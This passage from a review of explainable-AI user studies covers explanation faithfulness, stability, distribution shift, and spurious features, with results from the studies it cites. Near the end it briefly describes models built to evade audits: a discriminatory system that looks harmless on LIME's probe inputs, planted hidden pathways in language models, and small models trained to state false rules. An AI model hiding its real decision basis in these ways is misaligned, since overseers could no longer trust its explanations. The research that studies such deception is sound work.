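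- A study's result carries over to real use if loan officers at work would respond to the explanations as the participants did.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Mamun and colleagues describe a system that recognises people's activities from two motion sensors and may lose much of its accuracy if one stops working. An explanation of how the system weighs the sensors could be stable, easy to learn from and correct, but the system could still fail when a sensor does.

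### Should an explanation stay the same when the input barely changes?

If two nearly identical applicants receive very different explanations, it is natural to suspect that one of them is wrong. A simple measure of instability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

instability = |E(x′) − E(x)| / |x′ − x|

Here x is an applicant, x′ is the same applicant with slight changes, and E gives each feature's weight in the explanation. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites several papers as evidence that feature attributions are easy to manipulate, though the paper itself is about accidental defects.

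A high value may reflect the model rather than the explanation. Suppose the bank's model uses only debts if an applicant earns less than $30,000, and only credit history otherwise. It rejects an applicant who earns $29,999 because of their debts. It also rejects an otherwise identical applicant who earns $30,001, but because of their short credit history. The output is the same, but a faithful explanation has to change completely. An explanation that cited debts in both cases would be stable but false for the second applicant.

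An explanation is unfaithful if it stays the same when the model's processing changes. It also counts against an explanation if it changes when the processing does not. A stability score is therefore informative only if researchers also know whether the processing changed between the two inputs. Participants in user studies rarely get a chance to notice either problem, because they usually rate one explanation at a time and don't compare explanations for two inputs.

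### Test cases that resemble the examples

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) criticise a practice that user studies borrowed from machine learning. Researchers split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and choose cases for participants from the other. Both parts follow the same distribution, which is the best case for the model. Participants may also see an accuracy figure that describes only this best case. Ma notes that researchers usually estimate accuracy on validation data and that the model may perform differently in use.

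A random split also preserves spurious correlations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. If scanner type and fractures are correlated in the training images, they will also be correlated in held-out images from the same collection. People can then predict the network's outputs without knowing whether it uses the fracture or the scanner type, as with the two features that agreed in all 100 known cases.

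Even studies that test people on new inputs tend to choose ones that resemble the examples people have already seen. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 people tried to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 training pictures that the network represented as similar, along with the network's results on them. People who also saw saliency maps for these pictures were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not (p = 0.045). The gain was small even though the examples were chosen to resemble the test pictures, so it gives little reason to expect that people could predict the network's results on very different pictures.

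Time is another constraint. Alqaraawi and colleagues wanted to keep the study under 40 minutes to avoid tiring people, so they had to choose between covering many kinds of object and a few kinds properly. Liu and colleagues planned ten practice examples but cut them to five or six after pilot participants complained about the length. A study of distribution shift needs more cases than an ordinary one, because participants have to learn how the model usually behaves before they can notice that something has changed.

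### Decisions about unfamiliar cases

Liu and colleagues then ran the kind of study they were recommending. They trained linear models for three tasks, leaving part of each dataset out of the training. Two tasks were to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their release before trial and whether they would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained these models only on people aged at least 25 or 26. The third task was to identify someone's profession from a short online biography, and for this they left out biographies of fewer than 281 characters. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it.

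The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the models and from people who worked without any help.

| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating release terms | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

A study that used only familiar cases would have overstated all three models' accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The drops in accuracy are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose the age and length limits, and even the random sample of cases, to make the difference as large as possible.

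Liu and colleagues expected people to cope better than models with unfamiliar cases and to correct the models' mistakes. On familiar cases, people with help from a model did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but people never did significantly better than the model. In the two tasks about defendants, people working alone also became less accurate on the younger defendants, who were the unfamiliar cases. People with help agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones, but there was no such drop for unfamiliar cases in the task that used short biographies.

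Some participants could change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, these participants found the model's help more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but their decisions were no more accurate. They were also more likely to name age and race as important. The experiment can't show whether explanations help or hurt when the data shift, because everyone who saw the model's predictions while deciding also saw explanations of them.

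Few other studies have examined the problem. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on models under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) cites both teams to support the point that people often have to use models on data from unknown distributions.

A direct remedy is to tell people when a case is unlike the training data. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of this difference into a confidence score for health applications. The score helped participants trust only high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones, although it did not explain how the model had reached them.

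### When a faithful explanation hides a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people exactly how a model works offers even better protection. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation because it was the model itself.

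In the first experiment, ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. People who saw a two-feature formula best predicted the model's output on those ten. If the experiment had used only ordinary apartments, showing people a simple formula would have looked helpful and harmless.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model counted every bathroom at full value, so its predicted price was much too high. All groups that saw a model's prediction overestimated the price compared with people who had no model. Those who saw a formula corrected the model less than those who did not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where the researchers divided all prices by ten to make them more familiar.

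In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange layout. They also thought people who could work out the model's high price in advance might have stayed close to it. In the fourth experiment, they removed the prediction step and warned some participants, in red, that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The difference returned among participants who weren't warned, with those who saw the formula correcting the model less, but it was not significant among those who were warned.

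These results show that people can know a model's exact formula and still not apply it critically to an unusual case unless something draws their attention to the case. They do not show that understanding a model makes people worse at catching its mistakes.

The experiments also show why such tests are hard to run. The researchers wanted a real apartment for which their two-feature and eight-feature models made the same large mistake, but their data contained none. So they invented the apartment with three bathrooms, which had no true price to measure people's errors against. They also had to show the unusual apartments last, because people may trust a model less after seeing it fail.

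### Can people find a spurious feature?

Anyone can see from the floor plan that three bathrooms are too many for a one-bedroom home. A spurious feature is harder to spot because the model's answers look right until conditions change.

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. When they gave it pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, it labelled 97 percent of them "bird" or "dog" according to the background. The attribution methods they tested emphasised the background, so a careful viewer had a chance of noticing the problem.

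To find out whether people would notice, the researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of a picture.

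| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a spurious feature | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the three attribution methods tested by Adebayo and colleagues, the typical participant doubted the model with the spurious feature, and most said that the map had not highlighted what they expected. But opinions varied, and some people still recommended the model. The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models from the attributions, but the medians suggest a milder conclusion. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. People can't spot a model that relies on a spurious feature this way when the test pictures contain the same feature.

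The same study found that attribution maps can also fail to reveal distribution shift. In some settings, a network's maps for pictures unlike its training data looked similar to the maps from a network trained on such pictures.

The later study by Adebayo and colleagues asked whether it helps to know what to look for. They had 200 people rate dog classifiers on the same scale, and told one group about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested concept activation vectors and a method that shows the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

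| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only concept activation led people to reject the flawed model, and only when they had received a warning. Without one, people who saw explanations became less sure of the flawed model but didn't learn what was wrong with it. All three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and the influential training pictures produced the same rating for the sound model.

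The husky and wolf experiment was more encouraging, as most students named snow as a possible cue after seeing LIME's explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that it used a simple two-way classifier with an obvious bias, so the result may not apply to more complex models. The snow was also visible in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues tried a less visible signal, a slight background blur, and the explanation methods struggled to detect it even when the researchers knew it was there.

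Part of the difficulty lies in the explanation methods. The researchers also trained networks to estimate a child's age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. An attribution map can highlight the tag only if someone chooses an X-ray that has one, and concept activation requires the analyst to name the tag as a concept. The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it, so an analyst who suspected the tag could wrongly conclude that a sound network was using it.

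The researchers used a more direct test to tell which networks were sound. They took pictures that a network had not placed in the youngest group, added the tag, and counted how often the network's answer changed to that group. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85 percent of the time and sound if it happened less than 10 percent. The test doesn't need an explanation of the network, but the researchers have to guess correctly which feature to add.

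### Editing the input

People can run a similar test themselves if they can change the input. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 people work with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60 percent accurate on this task, while the models were almost 90 percent accurate, so participants couldn't do well just by trusting their own judgement.

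Participants first predicted the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident, without changing the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We". During practice, most groups saw highlights that showed which words mattered and updated as they typed. After every two practice reviews, participants got a test review without highlights. The table gives the results for a classifier built on BERT. The last two columns come from the test reviews.

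| Help during practice | Outputs predicted correctly | Outputs reversed by editing | Fall in model's confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of 40 important words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

If Arora and colleagues had measured only prediction, as most simulation studies do, they would have concluded that none of the explanations helped. But when participants edited reviews, those who had seen the weights and the word list reversed more than twice as many outputs as those who had seen no explanation. To predict an output, people have to weigh everything in the review, but to change it they need to know only a few words that matter. Editing also lets participants test their beliefs against the model.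 Someone who thinks that "family" makes a review look fake can delete the word and see whether the output changes.

But the most helpful explanation came from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT's classifications, not from BERT itself. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of a large set of reviews. Its weights, like LIME's, showed which words tended to change the output, not how BERT combined them.

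Other participants worked with a linear classifier and saw its actual weights. During the test, they lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for people who had seen no weights. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the interval in its table includes zero, running from −0.2 to 6.0. A perfectly faithful explanation therefore produced a smaller and less certain gain than an imitation did, although the two classifiers may not have been equally easy to influence.

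The test reviews came from the same dataset as the practice ones, so this experiment did not test distribution shift either. Participants could have noticed an unstable explanation as the highlights updated, but the researchers did not measure stability. The method also takes time, as each session lasted 90 minutes and participants saw the model's output for about 225 versions of the reviews.

### From the experiment to a real decision

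Prediction and editing tasks make people study the model, but a doctor or loan officer has a decision to make and may barely read the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference matters by using the same explanations in both situations.

Participants saw 24 pictures of plates of food. In the proxy task, they knew the true fat content and predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. In the decision task, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation. In both tasks, the explanation for half of the pictures showed each participant four plates that the AI considered similar, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. In one case it mistook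 apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

People trusted and preferred the similar plates in the proxy task, but the lists of ingredients in the decision task. A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have been wrong about which explanation people would want when making decisions. In the decision task, greater trust also did not mean better performance, because people trusted the lists more but recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates.

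Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to pay attention to explanations they might otherwise skim. They also watched people think aloud while making decisions, and suspected that talking made them put in more effort than they normally would, so this method can also make a study less like real use.

The decision task differed from real use because participants judged photographs online instead of planning their own meals. The researchers also simulated the AI, fixing its answers and errors in advance. Since no model's reasoning produced the explanations, the experiment can show how people respond to them but not whether they respond differently to faithful ones.

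### Agreement between models

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested generalisation in another sense, by giving one model's reasoning text to other models. They first removed any direct statement of the answer from the text. They compared five open-weight models on 100 medical problems, each of which required a calculation from a patient's notes. Pairs of models gave the same answer 25 percent of the time without reasoning text, and as much as 66 percent of the time with shared text. On a second set of problems, in which the models had to work out a rule from examples, agreement rose from 54 to 62 percent.

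Much of the agreement on the medical problems was agreement on wrong answers. The models' average accuracy never exceeded about 40 percent, whatever text they received, so both models in a pair could be right at most about 40 percent of the time. When 66 percent of pairs agreed, at least about 26 percent of all pairs must have shared a wrong answer. Similarly, further training of one small model raised agreement among the models that read its reasoning text from 11 to 39 percent, while their average accuracy went from 30 to 29 percent.

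Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning text from four sources. Text that produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings, though four sources are too few to establish a pattern. Participants rated how clear and easy to follow the text was, and many lacked the medical knowledge to use it in a task.

Pal and colleagues distinguish this kind of generalisation from faithfulness. Other models may draw the same conclusion from an explanation even if it does not describe how the first model reached its answer.

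## Does an explanation have to match the computation to be useful?

An explanation can help people even if it misdescribes how a model reached its output. Some philosophers see nothing unusual in this, because scientists often explain the world with models that are partly false. Other researchers reply that a false explanation of why a bank refused someone a loan may be worse than none.

### The case for idealised explanations

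The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, and philosophers call a deliberate falsehood like this an idealisation. But at low pressure and high temperature, the forces between real molecules hardly affect the result, so a student who learns the law also learns that those forces can be ignored under these conditions.

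Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that LIME works in a similar way. Critics object that LIME's linear model computes something different from the network it explains and sometimes gives different outputs, so it offers only an illusion of understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but points out that the same is true of scientific models. LIME's model is simple enough to follow, and it marks minor features as unimportant by giving them no weight. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones an applicant could make.

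Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compares such explanations to a subway map, which distorts distances but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. He also argues that an engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, although the theory is strictly false. But in another of his examples, from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, someone who thinks vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. Páez considers this case too simple to settle the matter for machine learning, but post-hoc explanations can fail in the same way. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model used race and gender, while its explanation cited jail terms and missed court dates. That error is closer to naming the wrong cause than to simplifying the right one.

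Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for a way to distinguish the two kinds of falsehood. Her example of a bad idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which an explanation may leave out or distort only what made no difference to the result.

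One way to test this is her elimination rule. Let b be the model, X the features of an applicant, and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The rule requires

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set of features Y within I

Under the elimination rule, removing any feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the decision unchanged. The rule can catch an error that fidelity misses. If a model uses race, an explanation that names only postcode can match every known decision, but it fails the rule because removing race changes the output. The rule should be paired with a measure that rewards brevity, since an explanation that lists every feature passes automatically.

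Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the rule. Papenmeier and colleagues came close by deleting every unhighlighted word in a tweet, but a full test would also delete each smaller group of words. Sullivan suspects that LIME and SHAP often fail the rule, partly because attackers can hide the most important feature from both. Such attacks are weak evidence about models that nobody designed to deceive. She also notes that a method may satisfy the rule for some decisions but not others.

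### Selective answers

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw on Tim Miller's 2019 survey of how people explain things to one another. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was drinking nothing, but not if it was drinking tea. An answer that covered every alternative would be too much to take in.

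This supports short explanations, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the alternative. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who score above 0.5. It starts each applicant at 0.8, subtracts 0.2 if they owe more than $15,000, and subtracts another 0.2 if they live in the Northside district.

| Debts | Lives in Northside | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | No | 0.8 | Approved |
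| Up to $15,000 | Yes | 0.6 | Approved |
| Over $15,000 | No | 0.6 | Approved |
| Over $15,000 | Yes | 0.4 | Rejected |

An applicant from Northside owes $20,000, and the model rejects her. If she asks why her neighbour with smaller debts got a loan, the answer is her debts. If she asks why a colleague across town who also owes $20,000 got one, the answer is her address. Both answers are true, but a bank that always compares her with the neighbour will never mention her address. Páez adds that answers to such questions still have to be factual. People's preference for selective explanations is therefore a reason to omit some factors, but not to give false ones.

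### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If it matched the black box perfectly, we could use it instead. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. This is a serious problem for the comparison with the gas law, because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, while an applicant who receives a LIME chart doesn't know whether it is reliable for her case.

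Even when the two models make the same predictions, the explanation may give the wrong reason. The misleading bail explanations made a discriminatory model look acceptable, and Rudin describes how an explanation could also make a model look discriminatory when it isn't. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history might never use race, but both features correlate with race in the data Rudin has seen. An imitation that used race could therefore match the model's predictions well and wrongly suggest that the original discriminates. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race.

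Her argument doesn't apply to every statement about a black box. "With debts of $15,000 or less, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the model in the table, although it is far from a complete description and could not replace the model.

Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. She reports that these are often about as accurate as complex models on tables of meaningful features. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Typing errors are also more likely on long forms. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges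 don't know this.

Readable models can even lead to better accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Fleisher answers that neural networks have an advantage in tasks such as translation and image recognition. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models. They disagree less about loans than they seem to, because loan applications are mostly tables of meaningful features, and Fleisher agrees that a readable model is preferable when it is about as accurate. A bank that chooses a neural network should therefore be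 able to show what it gains. A readable model still doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the experiments with apartment prices showed.

There is also agreement that users should know an explanation's limits. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. They want systems to offer more detailed and complete explanations as well as simple ones. Páez requires full disclosure of an explanatory model's limits, and Sullivan notes that the gas law works mainly because its users know where it is inaccurate.

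Being open about an idealisation may not be enough. A warning did not stop most law students from trusting the bail model when its explanation left out race and gender, and doctors judged classifiers by their highlights even when the highlights had very low faithfulness scores. If people can't act on a warning, an idealisation that works for experts may still mislead the public.

### When an accurate explanation misleads

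Some explanations describe the computation correctly but still mislead people. Jacovi and Goldberg examined text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call these highlights faithful, because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

But the selector receives the whole text and may in effect make the decision itself. In one of their invented examples, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is short. The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, so it chooses a negative rating and highlights only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same rating. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the rating positive.

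The selector could also pass on its decision through the position of the highlights, for example by choosing words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict the output from the positions alone. On film reviews, it was right 69 percent of the time for one system and 54 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions.

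They describe the problem as a gap between causal attribution, which is the account of what each part did, and social attribution, which is the purpose people read into it. Readers may assume that the model chose the highlights before deciding, as a fair summary of the input, or afterwards, as evidence for its decision. Both assumptions are wrong if the component that selects the highlights in effect makes the decision.

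Their remedy is to classify the full text first, then highlight words that produce the same output when the model receives only those words. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, but not that they include the most important one. If "Iran" made a model rate the film review negative, the word "disappointed" alone might still pass the check. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the reader wants to use the explanation.

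### Checking whether the decision was right

Suppose a loan officer reviews the Northside applicant's rejection and wants to know whether she would have failed to repay. The officer needs good evidence about her finances, which could come from a source with no information about the model. An explanation helps with this task if it is more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) uses this point to argue that developers should not choose explanation methods for their plausibility. The paper proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person and a model together can't do better than the more accurate of the two. For example, suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time and the officer 70 percent. If the officer accepts half of the model's outputs regardless of quality,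 they are right 75 percent of the time together. Now suppose the officer accepts 90 percent of the right outputs and 40 percent of the wrong ones, and decides the remaining cases with the usual 70 percent accuracy:

0.8 × 0.9 + (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.86

Together they now do better than either could alone.

The paper calls an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the output it explains is wrong. The researchers compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans and found that methods with more plausible heatmaps also produced more misleading ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a method that makes all its explanations more plausible also makes its explanations of wrong outputs more plausible. The definition also counts some faithful explanations as misleading. If a network uses the tumour but classifies it wrongly, a faithful heatmap will highlight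 the tumour, so it will look plausible and count as misleading.

The researchers also analysed decisions by 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours with an AI's help and rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. The ratings averaged 6.5 out of 10 when a surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it didn't. Plausible heatmaps may have persuaded the surgeons, but surgeons who had already reached the same diagnosis may also have rated the heatmaps more favourably.

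The best reply is that people's sense of plausibility is valuable as long as developers don't optimise explanations for it. When LIME highlighted snow in a picture of a wolf, students lost trust in the classifier because the reason was implausible. A method tuned to highlight animals would have hidden the classifier's reliance on snow. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly want explanations to make the model's steps clear, so that users can decide whether those steps are plausible.

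The 2023 paper accepts part of this. It would keep plausibility as an intermediate measure and score explanation methods by how closely their plausibility correlates with the quality of the model's decisions. In the researchers' earlier work on brain tumours, that correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Faithfulness can strengthen it by exposing bad reasons, but isn't strictly necessary. The fictional system that highlighted random punctuation whenever its classifier was wrong would also help the officer, without being faithful.

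### Using the system

An officer who handles hundreds of applications may want to know how the model usually behaves. "It prefers applicants with small debts" is a useful idealisation, provided the officer knows when it doesn't hold. In the table, debts change the decision only for applicants who live in Northside.

The applicant may only want to know one change that would get her approved next time, such as paying off $5,000 of debt. But Sullivan points out that such advice has to be right about the world as well as the model. If the model also counted savings, and the applicant used hers to pay the debt, her score might not rise. An explanation that changes one feature at a time could therefore describe the model correctly and still be bad advice.

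Sullivan would even allow advice to omit the main reason for a decision. If that reason was the applicant's gender, advice about what to change could not include it. The bank would then have to make clear that it was giving her advice and not explaining the decision.

### Contesting the refusal

If the applicant wants to challenge the decision, the true statement about her debts is no longer enough. The decision also depended on her address, and she might object that the address is a proxy for race. The bank's answer fails the elimination rule because it leaves out her address, and changing the address would change the decision.

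Although Fleisher defends idealisation, he agrees that the applicant is owed the truth in this case. If a bank tells her that her income was too low, but it decided for another reason, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation. Rudin's argument is also strongest here, because anyone can see both deductions in a readable model. Still, the applicant doesn't need a trace of every calculation, since it makes no difference to her case whether the model subtracted the points for debts or for her address first.

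### Repairing the model

A developer can work with less reliable explanations because they are easy to test. If LIME marks the address as important, the developer can change it, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. For this purpose, Sullivan accepts explanations that are only probably right. She also suggests combining several methods, since one attack that worked on LIME failed on SHAP, although she warns that this could overwhelm ordinary users. Rudin worries that the developer now has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

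In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a classifier labelled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Their method showed that the model would have chosen business from the body of the article alone. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to switch the label. A developer could use this as a lead and look at how the model handles headlines, even without a full account of its reasoning.

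### Ruling out hidden aims

Now suppose the bank bought its model from a vendor and fears that the model secretly favours the vendor's own customers in rare circumstances. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the Northside refusal wouldn't help if those circumstances didn't arise in that case. The bank needs to know what the model would do on every input it might receive, including ones nobody has tried.

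Explaining more decisions would not answer the question either. Slack and colleagues built a discriminatory system that behaved harmlessly on the inputs LIME generated, and the pathways Liu and Chen planted in language models were inactive on every ordinary test sentence. The bank would need either a model simple enough to inspect in full or evidence about the network's internal mechanisms that also holds for untested inputs.

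## What should future user studies assess?

To show that people have learned a model's reasoning, researchers need to know that reasoning and set a task that people can't do well without it. Few existing studies meet both conditions. The main proposals for better studies are to test whether explanations are faithful without people and whether they are useful with people, to study models with planted reasoning, to test people on changed or unusual inputs, and to have people audit a model.

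### What the existing guidelines cover

Rong and colleagues drew up guidelines from the studies they surveyed. They recommend including a group that sees no explanation, because a study that only compares explanations with each other can still rank one best even if none of them helps. They also recommend that participants resemble the eventual users. For example, a study of loan explanations for bank customers shouldn't recruit only computer science students. The table shows how their main recommendations relate to faithfulness.

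| Recommendation | What it helps to establish | Does it bear on faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| A group without explanations | Whether explanations have any effect | No |
| A group with random explanations | Whether the content of an explanation matters | Partly |
| A proxy task close to real use | Whether the result is likely to carry over | No |
| Measures of behaviour as well as self-reports | Whether people act as they say they do | Only if the task requires knowledge of the model's reasoning |
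| Preregistration of hypotheses and analysis | Whether researchers chose their analysis after seeing the data | No |

Comparing explanations with random ones can show that people respond to an explanation's content, not just its presence. But a false explanation that sounds sensible can also do better than a random one. Most law students trusted the bail model when its explanation hid its use of race and gender, and a random list of facts would probably have persuaded fewer of them.

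The checklist has no step for testing faithfulness. Rong and colleagues discuss such testing separately as an open research problem, and advise researchers to control and report both faithfulness and model accuracy as possible confounders.

### Testing faithfulness without people

Automatic tests can cover thousands of cases and don't depend on what people find convincing, so it makes sense to run them before recruiting anyone. But researchers have to choose a test. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found more than 100 mathematical definitions of desirable properties of explanations, including 23 of robustness. In the paper's own experiments, faithfulness mattered when people had to predict outputs or detect a forbidden feature, while robustness mattered when they had to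 say how a changed input would affect the output.

An automatic test can also reward general knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of models trained on three well-known datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending. They scored the explanations by whether a language model could use them to predict which way an edit would move the output. Guessing would score 0.5. Explanations from a language model with no tools for examining the models scored 0.74, slightly better than the 0.70 for a system that tested its claims on the models.

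The researchers then removed the most important feature from each model's data and retrained the model. The score of the explanations written without tools fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in the paper's table (0.68 in its text), while the system that tested its claims scored 0.71. The original score probably came partly from background knowledge, such as the fact that glucose matters in diabetes.

The task in a user study has to depend on the same fact about the model that the automatic test checked. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the explanation helped people because of what it correctly said about the model. Suppose an explanation correctly reports that a model relies on debts, and loan officers make better decisions when they see it. They may have learned that the model relies on debts, but the explanation may also have helped by making them read each application more slowly.

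### Planting the reasoning

Researchers can know which features a model uses if they train it to follow a chosen rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

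Language models replaced the study participants. One saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote a likely rule, and another used that rule to predict new decisions. The table compares their results with and without the model's explanations. The score for naming the right facts ranges from 0 to 100. Both missed and wrong facts lower it.

| What the model learned to state | Decisions predicted, no explanation | Decisions predicted, with explanation | Right facts named, no explanation | Right facts named, with explanation |
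|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1 | 80.5 |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2 | 56.2 |

False explanations lowered prediction scores by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error, but lowered scores for naming the right facts by 8 points. A study that measured only prediction could have missed most of the harm.

Zhong and colleagues also used the planted rules to check what interpretability tools detect. Whether a fact was in the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, a gradient-based method, but only about 2 percent with the logit lens, which converts activations inside the model directly into words. Most of the explainable variation in the logit lens scores came from which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. The logit lens therefore mainly showed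 what the model represented, while relevance patching showed more of what the decision depended on.

### Choosing the right change to the inputs

Performance on familiar cases can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones, but not every change to the inputs tests whether people know how the model reasons. Suppose a model relies on applicants' addresses, but participants believe it relies on their debts. If the heavily indebted applicants all live in one district, testing participants on younger or richer applicants from that district won't expose the mistake. The test has to include applicants for whom relying on debts would lead to a different decision than relying on addresses.

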